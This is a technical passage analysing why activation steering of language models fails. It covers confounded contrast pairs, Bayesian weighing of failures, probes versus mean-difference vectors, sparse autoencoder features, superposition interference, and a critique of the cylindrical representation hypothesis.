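Reversals mainly cast doubt on premise 3, that later layers respond to the vector in the same way on every input. If the vector were wrong but the response to it were constant, steering might have no effect or the opposite effect, but it would do the same on every input. The variation in Tan and colleagues' data that letters and wording could not explain may come from a response that varies between inputs. The concept could still be stored along one direction, and the later layers may be responding to something else in the vector.

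Damage is the weakest evidence against linearity. A concept can be a direction even if the model can't process arbitrarily large amounts of it. If steering works at a low strength and breaks the text at a high one, the likely cause is how far the activation has moved (premise 4).

Problems with the output measure (premise 5) are easy to overlook because they look exactly like problems with the model. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that plainly matched the intended topic, but the language model judging them gave them a concept score of 0. In a small trial, students were somewhat more generous than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

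Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vectors failed on such a test in one Llama 2 model but worked on free text in another. The change of model may explain the difference, but it is still a reason not to treat the letter a model picks as the behaviour itself.

Finally, the concepts people name may not match the ones a model uses (premise 6). Tan and colleagues offer two explanations, apart from small or poor datasets, for the behaviours they couldn't steer. Either the model does not represent the behaviour linearly, or it represents what people call one behaviour as several. In the second case, each of these could have its own direction, and a vector averaged over all of them might not match any of them well.

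Their comparison of models is relevant evidence on this question but doesn't settle it. The rank correlation between a dataset's steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training. Steering would fail in both models if the behaviour were badly defined, but also if it were well defined and both models had learned to store it in the same non-linear way.

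### How much a failure should change one's view

A steering failure can be evidence against the hypothesis without refuting it. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the failure should change our confidence in it, once we specify how probable the failure would be if the concept were linear and if it were not. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose we begin with a probability of 0.3 that a concept is non-linear. If it is non-linear, steering fails with probability 0.9. If it is linear, steering fails with probability 0.6, because any of the other premises may be false. After one failure, the probability of non-linearity is

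(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

The failure raises the probability that the concept is not linear from 0.3 to 0.39, so the concept is still more likely to be linear than not. The increase is small because steering was likely to fail either way. Even for a linear concept, modest doubt about each premise is enough to make the probability of failure about 0.6. If premises 2 to 6 each hold independently with probability 0.83, and steering fails whenever any of them is false, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 0.61.

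Suppose an experimenter has checked the vector, the measure and the other premises so thoroughly that steering would fail on a linear concept only 10% of the time. The same failure then raises the probability of non-linearity to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The failure may look the same in both cases, but it is stronger evidence here because the experimenter knows more about the other premises.

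How much a failure should change our estimate also depends on the kind of failure. If almost any vector damages the text at a high enough strength, then the probability of damage is close to 1 whether or not the concept is linear, and observing damage should leave our estimate at about 0.3.

Repeated failures count as separate evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose, as before, that steering fails with probability 0.9 if the concept is non-linear and 0.6 if it is linear. Five independent failures to steer the same concept would then raise the probability of non-linearity from 0.3 to about 0.76. But Tan and colleagues tested each vector on hundreds of questions, with the same layer and the same score throughout, so a wrong vector would have been wrong for all of those questions. Hundreds of reversals with one vector may therefore be little better evidence of non-linearity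 than a handful. Failures with independently made vectors and different measures would count for more.

### The case for drawing the inference anyway

Defenders of linearity can use this reasoning too freely. When steering fails, they can blame the vector, and if a better vector also fails, they can blame the later layers, then the judge, then the name of the concept. If they can always blame another premise, the hypothesis predicts very little, and a critic may reasonably ask what result would count against it.

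The Bayesian example shows that the more failures a defender is ready to excuse to protect the hypothesis, the less a success can support it. The table keeps the starting probability of non-linearity at 0.3 and the probability of failure for a non-linear concept at 0.9.

| Probability that steering fails if the concept is linear | Probability of non-linearity after a failure | Probability of non-linearity after a success |
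|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

In the bottom row, a failure hardly matters, and a success is only weak evidence for linear representations. Success may be even weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because non-linear concepts could be easier to steer than the 0.9 implies. A researcher who presents successful steering as strong support for linear representations is assuming something like the top row, and has to accept what that row implies about failures.

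In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a theory in which steering can fail even though every concept has a fixed direction. They allow these directions to overlap, and argue that the geometry of the overlap, rather than imperfect vectors, is the underlying cause of unstable steering. According to their theory, the difference between two activations does not contain enough information to determine whether steering will succeed on a particular input, so neither a success nor a failure on one input can refute the theory. It can still be tested, because Gao and colleagues also derive that the overall strength of the steering effect can be estimated in advance. Critics can fairly judge the theory by that prediction and give it no credit for being compatible with failures.

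The critic's complaint is strong against excuses a defender makes after seeing the result, but much weaker when someone measures the suspected premise beforehand. Billa did this for the claim that steering is sometimes weak because the concept is in a form that the model's output step cannot yet use. He applied the model's final output step directly to activations at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and recorded how often the correct answer ranked first. Across 24 families of concepts, the best accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. If high-accuracy concepts had steered no better than the rest, the explanation would have been wrong.

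This prediction worked for families that Billa had matched in format and number of answers, but in a more varied set of five families the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The logit lens was also most accurate near the end of the network, where we already have theoretical reasons to expect adding a vector to work.

Billa's interpretation of the failures repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. At layer 15 of the small Gemma model, a non-linear probe recovered the correct answer for more than 70% of the prompts in each of the five varied families, while the logit lens recovered it for none of them. He takes this to mean that the model encodes the concepts non-linearly at that layer. But the logit lens tests only one linear map, the one the model uses for its output, as he acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. If the model stored a concept along a linear direction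 at layer 15, and later layers rotated that direction to align with the output, the probe and the logit lens could still give these results.

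## Badly estimated directions

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can argue that steering failed because the model stores the concept along one direction and the experimenter added a different one. How plausible this is depends on what made the vector wrong, because more data corrects some errors but not others.

### Noise and confounding

The two texts in a contrast pair differ in the target concept and usually in other ways too, such as topic, length or tone. Averaging over enough pairs cancels the other differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but those confounded with the concept stay in the average no matter how many pairs there are.

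We can estimate how much data it takes to remove the noise. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Let μ be the vector that an unlimited number of pairs would give, and let r measure the scatter of the individual differences around it (their average squared distance from μ, divided by the squared length of μ). In a space with thousands of dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to μ, so a vector v made from n independent pairs satisfies

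cos(v, μ) ≈ 1 / √(1 + r/n)

We can estimate r for real behaviours from lengths that Braun reports. For each of his 36 behaviours, he compared the length of each pair's difference with the length of the average vector, at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For the behaviours that steered best, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector. For those that steered worst, it was more than four times as long, because differences that point in many directions largely cancel when averaged. If this ratio is M, r is about M² − 1, which gives 3 for the best behaviours and at least 15 for the worst.

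| Number of pairs | Cosine with μ if r = 3 | Cosine with μ if r = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Braun used 250 pairs, so noise can't explain much of the unreliability he found. Even with a length ratio of 6, the estimated vector would have a cosine of 0.94 with the true direction. Braun also found that, for most behaviours, a vector made from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one made from 500. Noise is a better explanation for unreliability in experiments with about ten pairs.

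Confounding is harder to rule out. Suppose the texts with the concept are also more formal, so that each contrast pair differs by 2 along the concept direction and by 1.5 along a perpendicular formality direction. The mean-difference vector is then v = (2, 1.5), which has length 2.5 and a cosine of 2/2.5 = 0.8 with the concept direction. Adding more pairs of this sort would give the same vector. Because the two directions are perpendicular, the error comes entirely from the texts and not from how the model stores formality.

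With a cosine of 0.8, v pushes the concept four-fifths as far as a vector of the same length along the concept would. The formality mixed into v can do more damage than this if later layers respond to formality unevenly. Suppose each unit of the concept raises the behaviour's score by 1 on every input, while each unit of formality raises it by 2 on some inputs and lowers it by 2 on others. Adding v then changes the score by 2 + 3 = 5 on some inputs and by 2 − 3 = −1 on the rest, whereas the clean vector (2, 0) would have raised it by 2 on all of them. An experimenter who saw only the results for v might conclude that the concept has no reliable direction, when it does have one and the examples used to estimate it failed to recover it.

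### Agreement between examples

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for properties of the training examples that predict reliable steering. They tested each vector on 500 two-option questions not used to make it. On about a third of the questions, steering made the target answer less likely relative to the other. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Braun's thesis covers the same experiments in more detail.

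Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours with more agreement or more separation along the steering vector. Agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Separation is the gap between the average positive and the average negative activation along that vector, divided by the spread within each group.

They also compared seven types of training prompt. The standard type, which Panickssery and colleagues used, takes the activation at an appended answer. The other six added an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, with or without the appended answer. Different prompt types gave quite different directions for the same behaviours, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no type clearly steered better than the others, and behaviours that steered badly with one type tended to steer badly with the rest.

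Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. In the thesis, Braun adds that better training data cannot solve the problem. This is reasonable, because if the examples were at fault, one would expect at least one of seven rather different ways of writing them to do better.

The results also fit a linear concept with faulty examples, though, because agreement does not measure whether a vector is right. In the formality example, every difference is (2, 1.5), so agreement is a perfect 1 even though the vector is wrong. An experimenter can fix this by making the concept texts more formal in half the pairs and less formal in the other half. The differences are then (2, 1.5) and (2, −1.5), which average to the correct vector, (2, 0), but agreement falls to 0.8.

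Something similar may have happened with the instruction prompts. For the versions without an appended answer, agreement was so high that vectors made from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours. Reliability still did not improve, plausibly because the two texts in every pair now differed by the same instructions, so the vector included any other differences between those instructions as well as the behaviour.

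Low agreement is just as ambiguous. In the standard prompts, the two texts also end in different answer tokens, such as "A" and "B". Suppose the behaviour contributes 1 to each difference and the choice of letter contributes 2, with a sign that depends on which letter is the target. If each letter is the target half the time, the letters cancel and the vector matches the behaviour's direction exactly, but agreement is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. If "A" is the target in 60% of the pairs, the letters still contribute 0.4 to the average, and the vector's cosine with the behaviour is 0.93. Braun treats the answer-letter bias that Tan and colleagues found as one case of the general problem that differences diverge. But divergence caused by the letters is not evidence about how the model represents the behaviour.

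One name can also cover several concepts, as Tan and colleagues suggested. Imagine a "desire for power" dataset in which 70% of the questions are really about money and 30% are about authority, and suppose the model stores each of these as a direction. If the money pairs differ by (2, 0) and the authority pairs by (−2, 2), the mean-difference vector is

0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 2) = (0.8, 0.6).

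The steering vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the money direction and −0.14 with the authority direction, so steering works on the money questions and slightly reverses on the authority questions. The average agreement is about 0.52. An experimenter would see low agreement and reversals on 30% of questions, much as Braun did for his harder behaviours, even though both concepts are perfectly linear.

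Braun's data do not exclude such mixtures. He reports that the lengths of the differences had a single peak for every behaviour, and takes this as evidence against complicated distributions with several clusters. But two clusters of differences with equal lengths and different directions would also give a single peak. The similar results from seven prompt types do not exclude mixtures either, because all seven used the same questions, layer and score, and a dataset that mixes concepts under one prompt type mixes them under all seven.

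The examples appear to matter more in the results for single questions than in the averages. Across behaviours, the effects of different prompt types were highly correlated, often above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and the effects of the five-example prompts were negatively correlated with those of many other types. Which questions go wrong therefore depends a good deal on the vector used. A non-linear representation could also produce this pattern, since different vectors would fail to capture it in different places, but the pattern counts against the claim that the wording of the examples hardly matters.

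The link between agreement and the size of the steering effect is partly due to vector length. When the differences point in less similar directions, their average is shorter, and Braun and colleagues mostly added it at its original length, so they steered behaviours with low agreement less strongly. The share of reversals is better evidence than the size of the effect because shortening a vector does not change the sign of its effect, at least while the response is roughly linear.

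Another of Braun's measurements doesn't support either side. For the behaviours that steered worst, the positive and negative activations overlapped along the mean-difference vector, but a linear classifier separated them completely. This would favour the defender if it showed that a good direction existed and the averaging missed it. However, Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that he had used to fit the classifier. Activations in this model have 4,096 entries, and in a space that large a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points almost regardless of how one labels them.

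Braun says his findings are correlational, and he suggests that agreement and reliability may both result from a coherent linear representation. A coherent dataset may explain both equally well.

### Why the size of the difference predicts nothing

A simpler diagnostic is the distance between the means of the positive and negative examples. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested it on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including double spacing, manipulation and imitating Marie Curie. They steered the model with mean-difference vectors at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the replies showed each behaviour. The size of the difference did not correlate significantly with the average score (correlation −0.045, p = 0.756).

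Bas and Novak measured something different from Braun and colleagues, so their results need not conflict. Braun's separation measure divides the gap between the groups by the spread within each group, and the agreement measure ignores length, whereas Bas and Novak used the raw gap. We should not expect the raw gap to predict steering success, because the confounded vector (2, 1.5) is longer than the clean vector (2, 0) but worse. Bas and Novak also used the final score as their outcome rather than the improvement over the unsteered model, so a behaviour that the model already displayed could score well with a useless vector.

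The results on the amount of data fit the noise explanation. With more examples, the vectors became shorter, but steering improved and the best multiplier became larger. Noise makes a vector longer as well as less accurate. The expected squared length of a vector made from n pairs is (1 + r/n) times that of μ. With r = 15, a vector from 10 pairs is about 1.6 times as long as μ, and one from 250 pairs is only 1.03 times as long. Extra data therefore removes length that came from noise, so the experimenter can raise the multiplier further before the remaining noise damages the text.

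### Probe weights make poor steering vectors

An experimenter can compute more than one direction for a concept, even from a flawless set of examples. A probe's weights are used to detect the concept in activations, while a steering vector is added to activations to change them. The two directions can differ, and the one that detects the concept better can be worse for steering.

Suppose the concept changes only the first coordinate, by 2, so that the mean difference is (2, 0). Within each group, the two coordinates also vary together for unrelated reasons, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept on its own, but subtracting it from the first cancels some of the shared variation. The standard formula for the best linear probe multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives (2, −2).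 The groups are 2 standard deviations apart along this direction, compared with 1.4 along the mean difference. But steering along (2, −2) changes the second coordinate as much as the first, even though the concept changes only the first.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three current models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They added a number λ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large one gives the mean difference. In the toy example, the probe is 45 degrees from the mean difference, while λ = 1.5 gives the direction (5, −2), which is 22 degrees from it. They tested 14 directions in this range, both as probes and as steering vectors. They compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on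 neutral sentences by the same amount, so that a direction could not score higher merely by disturbing the model more.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best probe was not the best steering vector. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. The best steering vectors lay closer to the mean difference than the probes did. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave the same result in 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. For truthfulness, steering with the probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect.

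For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker had found the directions on one set of texts and steered on another. When they matched the texts, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Much of the mean difference's apparent weakness therefore came from the choice of texts, which is another case of the confounding problem. They also computed their probes from a formula instead of training them, so the exact figures may differ for the probes most researchers use.

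Poor estimation explains why the probes in AxBench steered less than half as well as the mean-difference vectors. Probes may still be usable for steering, since *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that they steer much better when restricted to directions that strongly influence later layers. Poor estimation does not explain the reversals that Tan et al. and Braun found, because they were already using mean-difference vectors.

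### Failures that a better direction repaired

The strongest evidence that badly estimated directions cause steering failures comes from cases where researchers kept the same model and concept, changed only how they chose the direction, and got much better steering.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did this for sparse autoencoder features. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which shows what the feature detects but not what it does to the output. To give each feature an output score, Arad and colleagues first used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens its direction would promote most. They then amplified the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the leading token on that list rose.

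Features that scored high for detecting their tokens rarely scored high for producing them. A layer 8 feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Amplifying it did little at first and then made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 feature for hair had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features that detect tokens were generally common in the first half of the network, and features that produce them were common in the last third.

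Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The AxBench scores below are again out of 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, selected | 0.546 | 0.470 |
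| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement is correct relative to the original AxBench result. Relative to the same study's unselected features, the gain is a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so a good part of the improvement must come from other differences in the steering method. Because AxBench's concepts come from feature descriptions, discarding a feature probably also removes its concept from the average. If so, the selected features did better partly because they were tested on easier concepts. The filter convincingly identifies which features will steer, but it does not provide better directions for the concepts whose features it discards.

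*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (2026)* found that when features were selected by how strongly they were statistically associated with a concept, steering with more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve the result. This was apparently because features with little effect, or the opposite effect, began to outweigh the useful ones.

Amplifying an autoencoder feature changes the model's activations by a multiple of one fixed direction, apart from reconstruction error. Billa suggests that this method is non-linear and could reach concepts that a mean-difference vector misses. The autoencoder does use a non-linear step to decide how active a feature is, but if amplifying the feature steers a concept where the mean difference failed, then the concept can still be steered along a single direction.

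An experimenter can also improve a badly estimated vector by recording activations from different text or different tokens. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of activations in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered towards 20 targets, including mentions of cats or coffee, an emoji-heavy style, and refusal. The source text was an instruction to show the target behaviour followed by a question, the same text with an answer that showed the behaviour, or the answer alone. From each text they took either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. They searched the same layers and strengths in every case, and counted a reply as a success only if it showed the target and was readable.

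| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source had more than twice the success rate of the worst. Answers full of emoji gave a poor vector for producing emoji. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the difference between what a model has just written and what it is about to write. An activation taken at the end of an emoji-heavy answer reflects the text so far, and the model may not need that information to write another one. At the end of the question, the model has processed the instruction and is about to follow it.

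Ye and colleagues also propose a way to remove confounds from these activations, which still contain traces of the chat format and the question. They subtract the activation for a matched text that has the same ending but lacks the target part. They report that the resulting vectors steer better than those from ordinary contrasts.

It is less clear that the end of the prompt is always the right place to take activations. Braun also took them there for several prompt types, which did no better than the standard type, where activations come from the answer. The tests differed, since Braun scored a single answer token at one layer, while Ye and colleagues scored whole replies at the best layer and strength. But Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, also scored whole replies, and they built their vectors from averages over the model's answers because these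 steered better than activations from the end of the prompt. The comparison shows that the source of the activations matters a great deal, and that an experimenter who has tried only one source has not tested the concept very thoroughly.

### What a repair shows

If a better vector steers a concept that an earlier one could not, this refutes the claim that no fixed vector can steer the concept, at least to the extent that the new vector does so. It also means that the earlier failure was not evidence of a non-linear representation. Robertson and colleagues argue that when steering fails, a useful direction often exists, and that experimenters miss it because they fix one layer and strength for all concepts. By starting with the layers where the training differences agreed most, they needed about 40% fewer trials to get within 5% of the best result they found. Tan and colleagues' results are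 a reason for some caution, since trying every layer did not fix steering for the behaviours where it worked worst.

As with the trained vector in AxBench, successful steering does not show that the new vector is the direction in which the model stores the concept, because quite different vectors can have nearly the same effect. In Braun's comparison of prompt types, a cosine of 0.07 between two vectors means they are 86 degrees apart, so at least one must be 43 degrees or more from the true direction, whatever that is. Yet the prompt types steered about equally well on average.

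The fixes have also been incomplete. The best source in Ye and colleagues' comparison still failed on more than half of the attempts, and the selected autoencoder features scored about half as well as prompting. The average effect can also rise without fewer inputs moving the wrong way. In Braun's six most steerable behaviours, where the examples agreed and noise was negligible, between 9.5% and 22.5% of the questions still reversed, depending on the prompt type. A wrong vector alone cannot explain these reversals or those that Tan and colleagues found, so either the response to steering varies between inputs or the questions measure different things.

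Robertson and colleagues come closest to separating the errors that better prompts can fix from those they can't. For each concept, they combined 5 pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. If the prompts disagree on the same question, the experimenter can discard or average out the bad ones. For some concepts, the prompts agreed on each question, but the direction rotated from one question to the next. More prompts for the same questions would not remove this rotation, because the prompts already agree. Concepts with more rotation took longer to tune and steered less well even at their best. The correlation between the amount of rotation and the best result was −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between concepts. The rotation could come from a name that covers several linear concepts, a confound that changes with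 the question, or a representation that itself depends on context.

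## Linear concepts that overlap

Steering can fail even if the model stores every concept as a direction and the experimenter adds exactly the right one. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model stores more than d concepts (superposition), some of their directions must overlap. Adding one of these directions to an activation then also changes how strongly the activation appears to represent the overlapping concepts. This effect is called interference.

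### Three concepts in a plane

The smallest example has three concepts in two dimensions. If we spread their unit vectors as evenly as possible, they are 120° apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Adding a₁ to an activation raises its projection on a₁ by 1 and lowers its projections on a₂ and a₃ by 0.5 each. Better probes cannot remove this interference, because the three vectors sum to zero and any probe b therefore satisfies b·a₁ + b·a₂ + b·a₃ = 0. If a probe's response to its own concept is 1, its responses to the other two must add up to −1.

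Overlap alone does not make the effect of steering vary between inputs. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are unit vectors with a dot product of −0.5, and the behaviour's score is the projection on a₁ plus twice the projection on a₂. Adding a₁ then changes the score by 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 on every input, so steering fails uniformly.

Reversals on some inputs also require a non-linear response. A model in superposition has a reason to develop one, because it can keep weak interference out of its output by treating negative projections as zero. If the score counts only positive projections, the same push has different effects:

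| Starting activation | Score before | Score after adding a₁ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no concept present | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| a₂, second concept present | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the second row, steering raises the projection on a₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 and halves the projection on a₂, which has twice the weight. The effect of steering reverses on inputs that contain the second concept, even though every concept is linear and the steering vector is exact.

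### How much overlap a large space forces

Three concepts in a plane give a greatly exaggerated picture of the overlap in a language model. Garg and colleagues include a standard proof that a large space can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Choose m vectors whose d entries are each 1/√d or −1/√d at random. The probability that any two of them have a dot product larger than μ in size is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). A suitable set therefore exists as long as m is no larger than exp(dμ²/4). For the 4,096 dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this gives:

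| Largest overlap allowed | Number of directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 28,000 |
| 0.15 | 10 billion |
| 0.20 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

Most overlaps can be much smaller than the largest one. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), typical overlaps are about 1/√d when a model packs its features well, which is 0.016 in this case. A push of 1 along one concept would then change the projection on a typical other concept by 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the plane. If the signs of these changes are random, K of them add up to only about 0.016 × √K, so it would take about 4,000 other concepts, each as important to the output as the target, to produce a side effect as large as the intended effect.

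The directions in a trained model are not random, though. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives a formula for what a toy network gains by storing one extra feature as the exact opposite of an existing one. If the two features are independent and each is present 1% of the time with a value of 1, storing the extra feature reduces the error by 0.0099. Confusion between them when both are present adds back only 0.0002, because they rarely occur together. Steering often adds a concept to a text that would not normally contain it, so it can create combinations of features that were so rare in training that interference between them was barely penalized.

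Features that occur together may overlap so that each one strengthens the signal for the others. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features in this way. If "cat" and "pet" overlap like this, the overlap helps on ordinary text but makes it harder to steer towards one without the other.

There is some evidence that language models suppress small amounts of interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of six models and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect. The models were more sensitive to rotations towards single concepts, such as gender or wealth, than towards mixtures of two, whereas mixing random directions made almost no difference to sensitivity. Theories of computation in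 superposition predict this pattern, because a network that removes interference has to preserve real features. The difference is modest, however, as their fitted curve implies that a perturbation towards an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect.

If models correct small errors, interference from steering should appear mainly at high strengths. Braun also expects accidental changes to other features to increase with steering strength, and lists them as one of several possible causes of unreliable steering.

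### Does overlap predict side effects?

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the cosine between two steering vectors explains at most 19% of the variation in how much steering for one behaviour changes the other, for behaviours left out when fitting the prediction. If overlap caused most side effects, we might expect the cosine to predict them better. Steering for one behaviour could also change a second by a different amount than steering for the second changed the first. The cosine cannot capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

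These results are weaker evidence against overlap than they seem. Interference depends on one concept's stored direction and the other concept's probe, as Garg and colleagues point out, so the cosine between two steering vectors is the wrong measure of it. Suppose a model stores two concepts along (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and its later layers measure them with the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The side effect is asymmetric even though everything in this example is linear, because adding the first concept's direction leaves the second measurement unchanged, while adding the second concept's direction raises the first measurement by 0.5.

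Side effects can also occur without overlap. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one refusal direction changed how strongly the model's activations aligned with another, even though the two were perpendicular. Later layers can cause a change along one direction to affect another, even if the two don't overlap at the layer where the experimenter intervened.

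*SteeringSafety* (2025) examined steering's effect on behaviours it was not meant to change in 990 cases. The effect was harmful in 515 cases, beneficial in 343 and absent in 132, and the harmful changes accounted for 84.3% of the sum of squared changes. If these side effects came only from overlaps with random signs, they should help about as often and as strongly as they hurt. The imbalance suggests that general damage to the model's computation also contributes, since these models had already been trained to behave well and a disturbance was more likely to make them worse.

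### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao and colleagues propose a theory of overlapping directions, the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis, which drops only the linear representation hypothesis's requirement that independent concepts have perpendicular directions. Park and colleagues include this requirement for causally separable concepts, but most other versions of the linear hypothesis never had it. Evidence for the cylindrical theory would therefore not be evidence against linear concepts.

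The theory starts from a single input. Let r be the activation for an ordinary reply and r_c the activation for a fluent reply that expresses the target concept. Gao and colleagues assume that the difference between them is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

v_d = r_c − r = Σ αᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the direction of concept i, and αᵢ is the amount by which it changes. Suppose the target concept contributes (2, 1) and another concept contributes (1, −1), so that v_d = (3, 0). The axis is the direction of v_d. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. Because the contributions sum to v_d, their perpendicular parts must cancel, as +1 and −1 do in the example. Gao and colleagues regard a push along the axis as the ideal way to steer this input because it leads to a fluent text that expresses the target concept.

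An ordinary steering vector is an average over many inputs, so it will usually point away from the axis of any particular input. In a real model, it can deviate from that axis in thousands of perpendicular directions. Gao and colleagues summarize these with the plane spanned by two of them, the perpendicular part of the target concept and the direction in which the perpendicular parts of the other concepts vary most.

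A deviation can help or hinder, depending on its direction in this plane. For example, the steering vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) are equally long and both 18° from the axis. The deviation in (3, 1) should help because it is towards the target concept's perpendicular part, while the deviation in (3, −1) should hinder because it is towards the other concept's part. Gao and colleagues call the regions where the target concept outweighs the others sensitive sectors. Together, the axis, the plane around it and the sectors can be pictured as a cylinder.

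According to the theory, v_d does not determine which sectors are sensitive, because different mixtures can give the same v_d when there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, with the three vectors 120° apart, a₁ and 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃ are the same point. Gao (2026) adds in a set of conference slides, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, that inputs with the same axis can have sensitive sectors that point in opposite directions.

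This conclusion does not follow from the theory's assumptions. In their proof, Gao and colleagues score a deviation by its dot product with each concept's perpendicular part, then subtract the other concepts' total from the target's score. But the perpendicular parts sum to zero, so the other concepts' total is always minus the target's score, and subtracting it gives twice the target's score. In the example, the deviation (0, 1) scores 1 for the target and −1 for the other concept, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2.

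A deviation therefore helps whenever it points towards the target's perpendicular part. The target has a fixed direction, so if the target concept increases in two inputs with the same v_d, the same side must help both, though the amount can differ. The proof reaches the opposite result by letting the other concepts' total vary freely, which the cancellation rules out. To get opposite sectors for the same axis, the theory would need something more, such as a non-linear response like the one in the plane example.

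### Tests of the cylinder

The experiments could still support a version of the theory. Gao and colleagues steered Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat at two layers each, using 100 concepts from AxBench. A larger language model labelled each reply as normal, related to the concept or corrupted. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of 102 replies.

They first split the steering vector for each test input into a part along that input's v_d and a perpendicular part, and shrank the perpendicular part to zero in small steps. The more of it they kept, the lower the strengths at which the concept appeared and the text broke down. The text was most stable when they removed the perpendicular part completely.

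The theory predicts this trade-off, but we would also expect it simply because removing part of a vector makes it shorter. If the vector is 60° from v_d, removing the part perpendicular to v_d halves its length. At the same multiplier, the shorter vector should have less effect on both the concept and the quality of the text, whatever the geometry. Replacing the removed part with a random vector of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations.

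To look for the sectors directly, they optimized 20 vectors of increasing length for each input to make the model produce a target reply. They took the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane. In the Gemma model, the three directions accounted for about 95% of the variation, which is partly expected because every optimization started from a multiple of the same v_d. The loss, which is lower when the target reply is more likely and the original reply less likely, varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 around it, compared with 0.07 around a randomly chosen axis. Position around the axis therefore seems to matter, but only about a twelfth as much as position along it.

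Another test used a formula in which the steering effect is proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and v_d. For each m + n, Gao and colleagues chose the m that gave the best correlation with the data, and found a single peak as m + n varied. Because the exponents were fitted this way, the peak is weak evidence. The formula also gives no effect when θ = 0, which conflicts with the claim that a push along the axis is ideal.

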